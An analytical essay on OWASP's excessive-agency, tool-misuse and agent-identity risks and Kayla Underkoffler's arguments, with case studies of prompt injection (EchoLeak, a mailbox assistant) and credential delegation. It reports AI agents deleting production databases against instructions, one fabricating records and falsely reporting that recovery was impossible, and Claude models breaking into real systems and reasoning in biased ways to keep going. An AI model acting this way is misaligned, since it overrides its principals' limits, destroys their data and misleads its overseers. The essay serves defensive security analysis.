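# Kayla Underkoffler on tool misuse, excessive agency and the privileges of AI agents

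## Underkoffler's role and the OWASP idea of excessive agency

Kayla Underkoffler is Director of AI Security and Policy Advocacy at Zenity, a company that sells security software for AI agents. According to Zenity's author page, Underkoffler served in the United States Marine Corps before moving into cybersecurity, working in vulnerability management (finding and fixing known weaknesses in an organisation's systems), security operations and crowdsourced security. Underkoffler also helped write the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of security risks published in December 2025 by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose "Top 10" lists are widely used by security teams as checklists. In the slides *Agentic Security* (2026), John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the agentic list, names Underkoffler as one of the nine people in its core team. A profile in Infosecurity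 Magazine credits Underkoffler with helping to define several of the risk categories. The only entry Underkoffler reports having led is the first, on agent goal hijack (ASI01). Underkoffler commented on all ten entries, including those on tools and identities, in a December 2025 post on Zenity's blog, *The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

That post is also sales material. Underkoffler follows each risk with a remedy, and several of the remedies are Zenity products. Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, Michael Bargury, sat on the list's review board, and another member of the core team, Rock Lambros, now directs AI standards and governance at the company, according to OWASP's *Top 10 List for LLM & GenAI*. More than a hundred people contributed to the list, many of them from other vendors. But Zenity earns money if buyers accept Underkoffler's argument that agent security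 is a category of its own.

### The basic terms

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools. A tool is a function or connection that lets the agent act on other software, for example to send an email or query a database. The model only produces text. When that text is a tool call, the surrounding program runs it with the account or key the developer attached to the tool, then returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. So however good the model is, the damage an agent can do depends heavily on which tools the developer connected and what those accounts or keys allow.

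A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can confuse the two. Prompt injection is text that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. In the indirect form, an attacker plants the text in an email, web page or document that a model may later read. Least privilege is a much older rule from ordinary computer security that a user or program should get only the access its task requires. For example, a program that prints invoices should be able to read them but not change them.

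### Excessive agency and its three root causes

Excessive agency is OWASP's name for giving a model-based system more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* formally defines it as a vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever made the model malfunction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines it more briefly as the gap between what a system was meant to do and what it has permission to do. According to that text, the gap usually arises because developers grant broad permissions for convenience during prototyping and never withdraw them.

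OWASP traces the problem to one or more of three root causes.

- **Excessive functionality.** The agent can reach functions that its job does not call for. A developer wants an agent to read documents from a repository, and the ready-made tool can also modify and delete them. Or a developer tries out a tool, drops it for a better one, and forgets to disconnect the first.
- **Excessive permissions.** The tool has too much power on the system at the other end. A tool for reading a database connects through an account that can also insert, change and delete records. Or a tool that should fetch one user's files logs in with a privileged account that can open everybody's.
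- **Excessive autonomy.** The system carries out high-impact actions with no independent check, for example deleting a user's documents without asking the user first.

Excessive functionality and excessive permissions are easy to confuse. Functionality is what the tool's code can attempt, and permissions determine which of those attempts the other system allows. If a tool has a delete function but uses a read-only account, it has excessive functionality but not excessive permissions, and any deletion it attempts will fail.

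OWASP distinguishes all three root causes from the trigger, which is whatever sets off the harmful action in a particular case. An attacker may have planted an instruction, a user may have worded an innocent request badly, or a poor model may have made something up. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, likewise counts both attacks on agents and accidental harm from misaligned actions as agent security risks. The distinction matters because developers have far more control over the root causes than over the triggers. Of the eight preventive measures in OWASP's 2025 text, seven restrict the tools, the permissions or the actions that go ahead without approval. Only the eighth, on secure coding, deals with sanitizing the system's inputs, and none calls for a better model.

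OWASP also distinguishes excessive agency from improper output handling, a separate entry that covers programs that pass on a model's output without checking it properly. An application could check every output for malformed or dangerous code and still give its agent far too much access.

### The mailbox assistant

OWASP's worked example is a personal assistant that summarises a user's incoming email. The job only requires reading messages, but the mail tool the developer picked can also send them. An attacker emails the user a message containing a hidden instruction. The model follows the instruction, and the agent searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards what it finds to the attacker. OWASP gives one fix for each root cause, and any of them would interrupt this attack.

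| Root cause | What is wrong in the assistant | OWASP's fix | What becomes of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | The mail tool includes a send function | Use a tool that can only read mail | The agent has no send function to call |
| Excessive permissions | The tool's login allows sending | Log in with read-only access | The mail service refuses the request |
| Excessive autonomy | Mail goes out with nobody looking | Make the user review each draft and press "send" | The message sits as a draft until the user acts |

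The injection still fools the model in every row, but the fixes depend on different conditions. A read-only login works whatever the model produces and whatever the tool's code contains, because the mail service enforces it from outside the agent. More generally, OWASP recommends that the systems receiving an agent's requests check each one against policy, and that nobody rely on the model to decide whether an action is allowed. The review step is weaker because it works only if the user reads the draft before sending it.

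The example is also an easy one, because a summariser can do its job without being able to send anything. An assistant that answers mail needs both the send function and permission to use it, so the first two fixes, at least in the simple form OWASP gives them here, are no longer available. Least privilege removes the powers an agent doesn't need, but leaves it with necessary ones that are still dangerous.

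In OWASP's 2023 version of the scenario, in *LLM08: Excessive Agency*, the attacker uses the assistant to send spam from the user's mailbox rather than to steal data, as in the 2025 version. OWASP says in both versions that limiting the rate of outgoing mail would reduce the damage. That is a sensible defense against spam, which does its harm by volume, but it is much less reassuring against theft, since a single forwarded message may contain everything the attacker wanted.

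### From eighth place to third

Excessive agency appeared in OWASP's first list for language-model applications in 2023 as LLM08, the eighth of ten entries, and became LLM06 in the 2025 edition. OWASP kept the definition and the three root causes but updated the surrounding text to reflect how people now build agents. The 2025 text describes systems that call a model repeatedly, feeding earlier results into later calls, and adds a malicious or compromised fellow agent to the possible triggers. OWASP also relaxed its 2023 advice that a person approve all actions before the system takes them, and in 2025 asked for approval only of high-impact actions.

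In the 2026 edition, which OWASP (2026) dates to 3 August, excessive agency rose to third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. For the first time, OWASP weighed its experts' ranking against a large body of incident records. The list's founder, Steve Wilson, said in OWASP's September announcement that the 2025 edition had captured what practitioners were seeing, and that the project had now tested that expertise against thousands of real incidents.

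OWASP used incident data in its ranking but did not rank risks by incident counts alone. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), prompt injection would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts. OWASP kept it first, arguing that teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. Misinformation is among the most common risks in the incident data but ranks seventh.

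Bargury, quoted in OWASP's announcement, called excessive agency the risk on which expert judgment and the record "agree most clearly". Invicti, another security vendor, reads the data the same way in its *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. Excessive agency's third place therefore has broader support than prompt injection's first place. Some caution is still needed, because OWASP concedes in its argument about prompt injection that public records are a skewed sample. They probably over-represent failures that are hard for a company to hide, such as an agent deleting or sending something.

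### What the agentic list did with the idea

By the time of the 2026 edition, OWASP had a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP (2025) released it on 10 December 2025, after more than a year of work and a review by a board with members from the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, among others. In the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, its leaders Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario wrote that the project "had already talked about excessive agency", but that they felt they had to go deeper into the security of agents.

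The ten entries carry the prefix ASI, for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative:

1. Agent goal hijack, in which an attacker redirects what the agent is trying to do
2. Tool misuse and exploitation
3. Identity and privilege abuse
4. Supply chain vulnerabilities, meaning compromised tools, models or other components
5. Unexpected code execution
6. Memory and context poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts stored information that the agent will use later
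7. Insecure communication between agents
8. Cascading failures, in which one fault spreads from agent to agent
9. Exploitation of people's trust in agents
10. Rogue agents, which depart from their intended function

None of them is called excessive agency, and commentators disagree about which entries cover the idea. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02* presents tool misuse as extending the 2025 measures against excessive agency to multi-step work. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* calls identity and privilege abuse the "agentic evolution" of the older entry. Logan Kelly, of the vendor Waxell, divides excessive agency among ASI01, ASI02, ASI05 and ASI10, and leaves out identity and privilege abuse.

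The best support for separating ASI02 from ASI03 is the wording of the entries. Chris Hughes, who sat on the review board, quotes OWASP's definitions in Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Tool misuse is when the agent "operates within its authorized privileges" but uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe or unintended way, and OWASP's examples include tools with too much access. In an early draft of that entry, Gaurav Mukherjee and Riggs Goodman illustrated this example with an email summariser that can also delete or send messages without the user's confirmation. It is carried over from the mailbox assistant in the older list.

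A reviewer of the draft asked whether this was a classic permissions problem, with nothing especially agentic about it. The reply was that it was "ABSOLUTELY a permissions problem", but also depended on how the system was built and how the model used its permissions while orchestrating many tools at once. That description of the mechanism seems right to me, though the reply mostly agrees with the reviewer about the cause.

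ASI03 covers excessive power that is acquired rather than granted. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, classifies an incident as ASI02 if the agent stayed within the privileges it had been given, and as ASI03 if somebody abused credentials, delegation or inherited access.

The sources discuss excessive autonomy, the remaining root cause, mainly through a principle that OWASP calls least agency. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises this as giving an agent only the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. Hughes lists least agency next to least privilege among the measures against tool misuse.

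Kelly's version is also partly right, because the agentic list sorts some harms by what triggers them. Sotiropoulos's slides illustrate agent goal hijack (ASI01), the entry that Underkoffler led, with a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction, the user later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, and the agent sends earlier messages and attachments out of the company. Apart from the product's name, this is the same as OWASP's mailbox example. The same event can therefore count as a hijacked goal or as a misused tool, depending on whether one looks at how the model was misled or at what it could access.

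This kind of overlap does little harm in an index. The registry's compilers allowed several ASI codes per record and could give at least one to all 451 records within the list's scope. The overlap causes more difficulty for someone who wants to know what to fix. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) found both OWASP lists accessible and useful for testing, but too coarse about how attacks proceed and hard to turn into specific controls. A developer who wants the plain diagnosis of too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy still has to go to the language-model list. OWASP has kept the entry there and, according to Invicti, now points readers from it to the agentic list for cases where the model is an actor in its own right.

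### Underkoffler's reason for a separate list

Underkoffler defends the separate list with a short history. Early machine-learning systems classified and predicted. Language models added reasoning and conversation but still mostly generated output. Agents plan, fetch data, call tools and change things inside a business. The usual defences, which date from the language-model stage, are filtering prompts, watching for leaking data and hardening the document stores from which a model retrieves information. Underkoffler argues that these leave out planning, tool calls, memory and delegation, where the operational risk now lies, and that security teams have to control "what agents do, not just what models generate".

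The shift from output to action explains where the damage happens in the mailbox case. The stolen mail leaves through a tool call, and a filter that looked only at the assistant's summary would miss it. The shift is a somewhat less convincing reason for a new list, because OWASP had defined excessive agency in terms of damaging actions since 2023. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) contrasts the agentic guidance with an earlier threat model built around a single inference, one prompt and one answer, but the 2025 text on excessive agency already described repeated model calls and hostile fellow agents. That text did not cover memory that persists between tasks or authority that passes from one agent to the next, and those gaps are a better reason for the second list.

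## Tool misuse: harm from actions the agent was allowed to take

Underkoffler's main claim about tools is that an agent can do serious damage without exceeding its permissions. If so, a company that has carefully checked what each agent may access still doesn't know whether its agents are safe. Underkoffler makes the claim in the Zenity post on the agentic list, mostly in comments of a sentence or two on individual entries. *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security*, a January 2026 opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, gives a fuller version. The piece is very probably Underkoffler's too, since the magazine has an author profile for Underkoffler and the piece repeats the Zenity post's short history of AI and some of its wording.

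### The argument in steps

Underkoffler doesn't set the argument out formally. Put together from the comments, it runs roughly like this:

1. Agents plan their own work, choosing which tools to call, and in what order, while the task is under way.
2. Agents "cannot reliably distinguish instructions from context", so text from outside can change what they are trying to do.
3. An agent can therefore put a legitimate tool to a harmful use, because somebody has manipulated it or because it has misread its instructions.
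4. So access rules alone don't settle whether an action is safe, and companies must also govern how agents use what they can access.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that agents choose their own sequence of calls. In an ordinary program, the developer writes the sequence, so a reviewer can read the code and the permissions together to work out what will happen. With an agent, the permissions only limit what it can do. An agent with ten tools can make five calls in 100,000 different sequences, even before counting the different inputs to each call. Galileo draws this contrast more explicitly than Underkoffler does, and adds that agents also choose the parameters of each call.

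The claim that agents confuse instructions with context is well supported, since a language model takes in both as one stream of text. OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten entries on its agentic list, according to *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, Help Net Security's article on OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. But Underkoffler's conclusion doesn't depend on this weakness. A model that resisted every injection could still misread a request and delete the wrong folder, and Underkoffler explicitly lists misinterpreted instructions among the causes of tool misuse.

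The opinion piece also makes the stronger claim that in many cases the most damaging scenarios involve an agent doing something it was "technically allowed to do". This is a claim about frequency, but the piece gives no count or incident to support it.

### What counts as tool misuse

Under OWASP's definition of tool misuse (ASI02), the agent stays within its authorised privileges. The passage Hughes quotes gives deleting valuable data, calling costly services too often, and sending information out as examples of harm. For tools that are themselves malicious or impostors, Mukherjee and Goodman, who drafted the entry, refer the reader to supply chain vulnerabilities.

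Agent goal hijack (ASI01) refers to a cause of harm, an attacker's manipulation of the agent, while tool misuse refers to what the agent does with its tools. One incident can easily involve both. TechRepublic describes a chain reaction in which a hijacked goal leads to tool misuse and then to cascading failures. Tool misuse can also occur without a hijack, when an honest user makes an ambiguous request.

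Tool misuse can be hard to distinguish from identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) when one agent acts through another, so the discussion of the ASI02 draft produced a test. If agent A gets agent B to do something harmful by posing as somebody else, for example with a fake token, the problem is identity. If A only persuades B to run a harmful operation that B already had authority to run, it is tool misuse. When A does both, identity counts as the primary cause if the impersonation made the misuse possible.

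### An invented example: the invoice agent

Suppose a company gives an agent two tools. One reads supplier invoices, and the other sends email, because the agent has to answer suppliers' questions about payment. Someone submits an invoice containing a hidden instruction to send over the prices other suppliers charge. The agent reads the other invoices and emails the prices.

The invoice system checks the agent's account and correctly finds that it may read invoices. The mail system does the same for sending mail. The harm comes from moving data from one call to the next, which neither check covers. The leak could also happen without an attacker, if the agent answered a genuine question and attached the wrong supplier's statement.

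Help Net Security explains that a single injected prompt can cause this kind of theft when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. The researcher Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The invoice agent has all three properties and needs all three to do its job.

OWASP's contributors had some trouble classifying this pattern. The draft of ASI02 included a very similar case, in which an agent reads a database, exports the results to a file and emails it to an outside domain. A reviewer thought the case belonged under identity and privilege abuse, and a drafter agreed to remove it. But Galileo's list of attack patterns in ASI02 includes an internal query whose results go to an outside address. Tool misuse looks like the better category, since nobody in the example steals or borrows a credential.

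The company could stop the theft with a finer access rule that lets the agent read only the invoices of the supplier it is dealing with, and write only to the address on file for that supplier. Underkoffler's conclusion would therefore be too strong if it meant that no access rule could help. The example supports the narrower conclusion that permissions set tool by tool are not enough, and that somebody has to write rules that fit the task.

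### Two cases with an attacker

EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, is a well-documented real case. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), security researchers at Aim Labs discovered the flaw, and the attack worked without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions failed to stop it, and the data left through a Microsoft service that the security policy already trusted. The flaw was fixed before it became public, and analysts found no sign that attackers had used it.

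EchoLeak directly supports the claim that outside text can turn an agent's legitimate access against its user. Sotiropoulos notes in the slides that Copilot leaked the data using the victim's own permissions. It is less clear that Copilot needed all of that access. An assistant that summarises somebody's mail and files has to read them, but it doesn't need a way to send data out unnoticed, and closing such a route is ordinary network security. Sotiropoulos says that "zero trust", the practice of checking every request and trusting none by default, still matters but is not enough alone.

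In the launch post for the agentic list, Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant, as their example of tool misuse. There too, the harmful instructions came from an attacker. They describe the case only in a phrase about agents that used legitimate tools for destructive ends, which is too little to tell whether the assistant had more access than it needed. The case therefore adds little to the argument.

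### Replit and other accidents

In 2025, with no attacker involved, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a production database, the live one a business runs on, despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Help Net Security reports that the assistant also fabricated thousands of records and falsely said that nobody could undo the deletion.

When Replit's assistant deleted the database, its account permitted the deletion but its instructions forbade any change. The deletion was both technically allowed and explicitly forbidden, two things the opinion piece contrasts. An instruction to a model is not an access rule, because nothing outside the model enforces it.

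In a later post, Zenity describes a similar case at the company PocketOS. An agent in the coding tool Cursor was pursuing a legitimate task when it deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds, violating every rule in its system prompt. Zenity concludes that "allowed is not the same as aligned", which is also Underkoffler's point. The case also shows that a written rule gives little protection when the agent's account permits what the rule forbids.

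Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify the Replit incident under rogue agents (ASI10), not tool misuse, and describe it in terms of misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. The false report about recovery makes that choice understandable. But the definition of rogue agents that Hughes quotes covers "malicious or compromised" agents, and there is no sign that anyone had compromised Replit's. Deleting valuable data is also the first example in the definition of tool misuse. Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI02*, a security vendor's guide to tool misuse, opens with a comparable accident: in December 2025 a developer asked Google's coding assistant to clear a project's cache, and it deleted the entire drive. A company that counted its incidents by OWASP category could therefore get quite different totals depending on who classified them.

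### Claude models in real systems

In July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access and set no limits on where to look, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open to them. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August.

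Anthropic was most concerned about the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

These incidents only partly fit the idea of a permitted action. The models were instructed to attack and used the tools provided for the exercise, but the organisations they entered had authorised nothing, and to those organisations these were break-ins. Whether an agent "operates within its authorized privileges" depends on whose authorisation is considered, which OWASP's definition doesn't specify.

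The incidents are much better evidence that agents choose their own sequence of actions. Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work with no human turns in between. Mythos 5 tried several ways of getting the account it needed to publish the package, and when they failed it went back and found another, a sequence nobody could have reviewed in advance.

### Is this just over-permissioning?

A sceptic can reply that most of these harms are just the old problem of giving a program too much access. Mukherjee and Goodman's reviewer raised this about the email summariser, and the drafters agreed that it was a permissions problem. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar responds to Anthropic's disclosure by arguing similarly that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still determine how such incidents turn out. Anthropic largely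 concedes this for its own tests. It believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet, though it adds that Claude should behave well when such barriers fail.

The objection holds for most of the accidents. An assistant told to change nothing doesn't need permission to delete a production database, and a read-only login would have blocked the deletion at Replit. Clearing one project's cache requires access to only one folder. Under OWASP's older entry, these are cases of excessive permissions, and giving them a new heading may distract people from an easy and well-understood fix.

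The access an agent needs changes with its task. A coding agent may have good reason to alter a database on Monday and none on Tuesday, once a manager has frozen all changes. Whoever granted the permission on Monday did nothing wrong, and a periodic review of access rights would probably miss the problem. So even when over-permissioning is the correct diagnosis, a company may still need permissions that change with the task, which many access systems weren't built to provide.

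The objection fails when the agent needs the dangerous permission to do its job, as the invoice agent does. In another example, from Sotiropoulos's slides, an agent has a tool for deleting old records, and an attacker's input leads it to treat current records as old and delete them. The agent must be able to delete records, and any record may eventually be old enough to delete. A reviewer of the ASI02 draft suggested a case without an attacker, in which an agent takes a wrong income figure from a document and enters it in the company's accounts. The agent uses the right tool with the right access, and checking its login can't show whether the figure is correct.

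These are Underkoffler's best examples, and they are all hypothetical. The accidents that actually destroyed data mostly involved access the agent didn't need at the time. On this evidence, the opinion piece's claim about the most damaging scenarios is true in the weak sense that the agent's account permitted the action, but there is much less evidence that granting the permission was reasonable.

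### What an agent did, and why

In the Zenity post *Bridging AI Safety and AI Security*, written after a 2025 AI safety meetup in New York, Underkoffler explains that the guardrails security teams know best help them trace an agent's activity to see what it was doing. Underkoffler assigns the question of why the agent made a particular decision mostly to AI safety, the field concerned with building trustworthy and aligned systems. Underkoffler wanted the two communities to work together, partly because the long divide between security staff and software developers had gone badly.

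The division matters in practice when an agent misuses a tool. The invoice agent's log would show a permitted read and a permitted email whether the cause was an injected instruction, a badly worded request or a plain error, so the company could not tell from the log what to fix.

Anthropic's incidents show that even a model's developer can struggle to explain why it acted as it did. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that they were in a simulation. By September, it had changed its mind after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity. It now found that the models had pursued the task recklessly and had been biased in their reasoning, reading the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic also conceded that it should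 not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. Its basic account of what the models had done in the first three incidents stayed the same.

Similar actions also had different causes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer evidence that the environment was real had little effect on Mythos 5 until that evidence was unambiguous. A clear statement of which systems were in scope might well have stopped Opus 4.7, but there is less reason to think that clearer signs that the environment was real would have stopped Mythos 5.

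This is awkward for some of Underkoffler's later recommendations. The December 2025 Zenity post calls for "runtime intent analysis" against goal hijack and promotes Zenity's "intent-based engine" as a defence against rogue agents. Both require a security product to determine, while the agent is working, something close to the "why" that Underkoffler had assigned to AI safety. Anthropic had full access to its own models and still got its first explanation wrong. One set of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. But Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in tests, so it may be possible to block an action even when it is hard to explain.

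OWASP's 2026 report goes further than Underkoffler's call for collaboration. According to Help Net Security, it argues that companies can no longer assign safety and security to separate teams when systems act autonomously on production data. Its example is the Replit accident, because an attacker using prompt injection would exploit the same permissions that made the accident possible. The company can therefore limit the damage without knowing why the agent acted.

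## Agent identities, inherited access and the missing inventory

An agent can only misuse what it can reach, so a company that wants to limit the damage has to know which agents it has and what they can access. Underkoffler argues that most companies don't know this. *Your AI Agent Inventory Is Incomplete*, a May 2026 post on Zenity's blog, gives the fullest version of the argument, parts of which appeared in earlier posts.

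### How an agent comes to hold access

Suppose a sales manager wants an agent to summarise customer calls and connects it to the company's customer database. Once the manager approves the connection, the database issues a token, a long string of characters that the agent uses in place of a password. The token's permissions usually can't exceed the manager's own, but they can easily exceed what a summary requires, because the manager clicked "allow" on whatever the agent requested. From then on the agent presents the token with each request, whether or not the manager is at work.

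The token is a non-human identity, meaning an account, key or token that a system uses to recognise software and grant it access. An agent may hold several of these identities or share one with other agents, so a count of non-human identities is not a count of agents.

Underkoffler writes that each connection of this kind creates a new credential, which hardly anyone adds to the company's central list of identities. The manager may later change jobs or lose interest, but the token often keeps working. Underkoffler's own example is an agent that a developer built six months ago to try out an idea. It is still running and still has its access, and there is probably no record of who owns it. Software vendors also add agents to products the company already uses, and sometimes switch them on by default.

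Forgotten credentials are an old problem. Resilient Cyber's *Identity Is the Agentic AI Problem* notes that OWASP's 2025 list of risks from non-human identities already included accounts that nobody closed, leaked keys and excessive privileges. Agents have all of these problems, and they are also less predictable than older software and can pass authority along a chain of other agents.

### Delegation and the confused deputy

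Delegation means one party lets another act with some of its authority. The sales manager delegates to the agent, which may hand part of the job to a second agent. The target system receives a valid credential each time, but it may have no information about who asked for the action or whether that person could have taken it directly.

This can create a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer rights tricks into acting for them. For example, a payroll officer builds an agent to answer questions about holiday allowances, connects it to the personnel system with their own login, and shares it with the whole company. A colleague with no access to that system asks the agent for the director's salary. The agent can look it up because the personnel system checks the officer's rights instead of the colleague's.

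OWASP covers this under identity and privilege abuse (ASI03). Hughes summarizes the entry as exploiting trust and delegation to gain access, for instance by manipulating a delegation chain or the roles an agent inherits. It also covers credentials that stay in an agent's memory after a task and leak into a later one. PointGuard AI adds the example of attackers who register a fake agent under a name like "Admin Helper" so that other agents will trust it.

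Sotiropoulos gives an example in which a coding agent holds a powerful token for GitHub, a site where developers store their code. When the agent hands a task to a second agent that was supposed to have few rights, the token leaks to the second agent. An attacker sends the second agent a request, and it uses the token to delete a private code repository or make it public.

OWASP recommends permissions that cover one task and then expire, a separate identity for each agent, and fresh authorisation for each action. Commenting on ASI03 in the December 2025 Zenity post, Underkoffler similarly calls for least privilege, explicit boundaries between identities and a block on unauthorised delegation.

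There is less public evidence for ASI03 than for some other entries on the agentic list. In the list's launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a real incident or exploit for six of the ten entries, but for ASI03 they mention only leaked credentials in general, and the GitHub case is hypothetical. Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident is a real case of an agent abusing credentials, but the model took them from a machine it had compromised rather than inheriting them.

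### Service accounts, insiders and amateur builders

On identity, Underkoffler mainly recommends that companies treat agent identities "like privileged service accounts", with monitoring and enforcement for as long as the identities exist. A service account belongs to a program, such as one that makes nightly backups. A privileged service account can read or change a great deal, so a careful company keeps its password in a vault, changes it regularly, logs each use of the account and closes the account when the program is no longer used.

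Only 34% of organisations regularly rotate or audit their service accounts and other non-human identities, and 11% do so continually, according to ASIS International's report on a 2026 Sophos identity survey. If the rest treated agents as they treat service accounts, the agents would get very little attention. Underkoffler's advice therefore helps only if it refers to good practice, as its mention of continuous monitoring suggests.

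In *Securing Agentic AI and Citizen Development Starts with Policy and Standards*, Underkoffler compares agents to insiders, people who can do harm because they already have legitimate access. Because agents make decisions on their own and can get round traditional controls, Underkoffler wants companies to monitor them continuously, "potentially even more rigorously than human users". There is a decent case for this, since an agent can work through the night faster than any employee could and isn't deterred by the fear of losing a job.

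But a company can't watch its agents more closely than its staff if it can't tell them apart. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, surveyed organisations for *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026), and 68% said they couldn't clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. When an agent works through an employee's login, the log shows the employee's name. So the insider comparison depends on giving each agent its own identity.

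Underkoffler also writes that much of today's agentic AI comes from "citizen developers", business staff who build agents on platforms that require little or no programming. Underkoffler is enthusiastic about this and wants security teams to support it, but these builders may not see the risks. The payroll officer in the example above, who has probably never designed access rules, could easily fail to ask whose rights a shared agent uses.

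The share of the total risk that comes from such people is harder to estimate. Professional developers make similar mistakes, and OWASP's examples of excessive permissions are mostly about developers who connected a tool through too powerful an account. The person who lost a drive after asking Google's coding assistant to clear a cache was also a developer. Underkoffler gives a figure for how many builders are amateurs, but no figure showing whether their agents cause more harm than other people's.

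### The inventory programme

The May 2026 post turns these concerns into a programme. The company first finds every agent it has, including those nobody reported, by scanning continuously. It then sorts them into three groups:

- known agents that operate within approved limits
- known agents whose permissions or settings depart from policy
- unknown agents that never had a security review

Underkoffler says that each group needs a different response but doesn't describe them. Presumably the company would correct the second group's access, and either review the unknown agents or switch them off. Every agent also gets a named business owner. This is sensible because the person whose department uses the agent is more likely than a security analyst to know whether anyone still needs it. Finally, the company removes surplus permissions and stops agents from sharing credentials, which Underkoffler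 says it can often do without buying new tools.

Zenity sells the scanning, so it matters whether a company could make a useful start without it. Ismael Valenzuela, who also puts the inventory first, writes in *The Agent Identity Problem*, published by the security training institute SANS, that most organisations lack one because nobody has formally taken on the job, not because it is technically difficult. A company could begin by getting a list of connected applications and active tokens from its main software platforms. The list would miss some agents, particularly those that staff run on their own machines or through personal accounts, and the case for a scanner is stronger for these.

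Few companies seem to have got far in keeping track of their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports a survey commissioned by Strata, an identity vendor. Only 21% of organisations kept a real-time register of their agents, and another 32% had records that were not real-time. 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in all their environments.

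An agent can be known, owned and within policy and still do harm with access it needs for its job. This is also a limit of an inventory, and the three groups tend to obscure it.

### Checking the figures in the post

Underkoffler supports the programme with a run of statistics. Several of them turn out to mean something different at the source.

In the post's summary, Underkoffler writes that Fortune 50 organisations have upwards of 150,000 agent-related resources and that non-developers built 82% of them. In the body, Underkoffler attributes the 150,000 resources to financial companies and the 82% to pharmaceutical companies, which had over 2,000 agents shared across the organisation. In Zenity's customer figures, the 150,000 resources belong to one financial customer, and non-developers are 82% of the people building these systems at one pharmaceutical customer. That percentage doesn't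 directly measure the share of agents non-developers built. If a few developers built most of the agents there, non-developers could make up 82% of the builders but account for a small part of what the company runs. Zenity's figure of 2,000 includes apps as well as agents.

The pharmaceutical figures are also fairly old, since Zenity's *Secure AI Agents Everywhere* already included them in February 2025. But the merged version has begun to appear elsewhere. NHI Mgmt Group's *AI agent inventory gaps are widening enterprise risk in 2026* cites Zenity for the claim that amateurs built 82% of "those agents" in environments with 150,000 resources, a claim that neither customer's figures support.

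The post's next figure, 144 non-human identities for every human one, comes from Entro Security, which sells tools for managing such identities. Cabra writes in *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl* that Entro analysed more than 27 million identities, but the data reflect its own customers rather than a random sample of companies. Underkoffler adds that the ratio rose 44%. Entro reports that the number of non-human identities grew 44% and the ratio rose 56%, from the 92 to one that its *The NHI & Secrets Risk Report* (2025) gives for a year earlier. Both of Entro's growth figures can be right only if the number of human identities fell by about 8%, which may mean that Entro had a different mix of customers in the second year. Valenzuela puts the ratio at 50 to one. These ratios count all automated accounts, including backup scripts, so they can't show how many agents a company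 has.

The claim that 97% of non-human identities have excessive privileges is weaker. It comes from an earlier Entro Security report, *2025 State of Non-Human Identities and Secrets in Cybersecurity* (2025). Help Net Security's *The proliferation of non-human identities* also gives 97%, but a copy of the report gives the figure as 90% of tokens. Entro combined customer data with surveys and published material, gave no sample size, and conceded that its customer base might bias the results.

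Entro's later analysis of 27 million identities found that nearly 9% of the non-human identities in Amazon's cloud had more access than they used. Cabra thinks the true share is higher at companies that pay less attention to the problem, and the figure covers only one part of a company's systems. Even so, 9% and 97% are too far apart for anyone to quote the larger number alone. Underkoffler also writes that 62% of identities in Amazon's cloud had been inactive for 90 days but kept their permissions. This is hard to reconcile with the 9%, since an idle identity has more access than it uses almost by definition, so the vendors are probably measuring different things under similar names.

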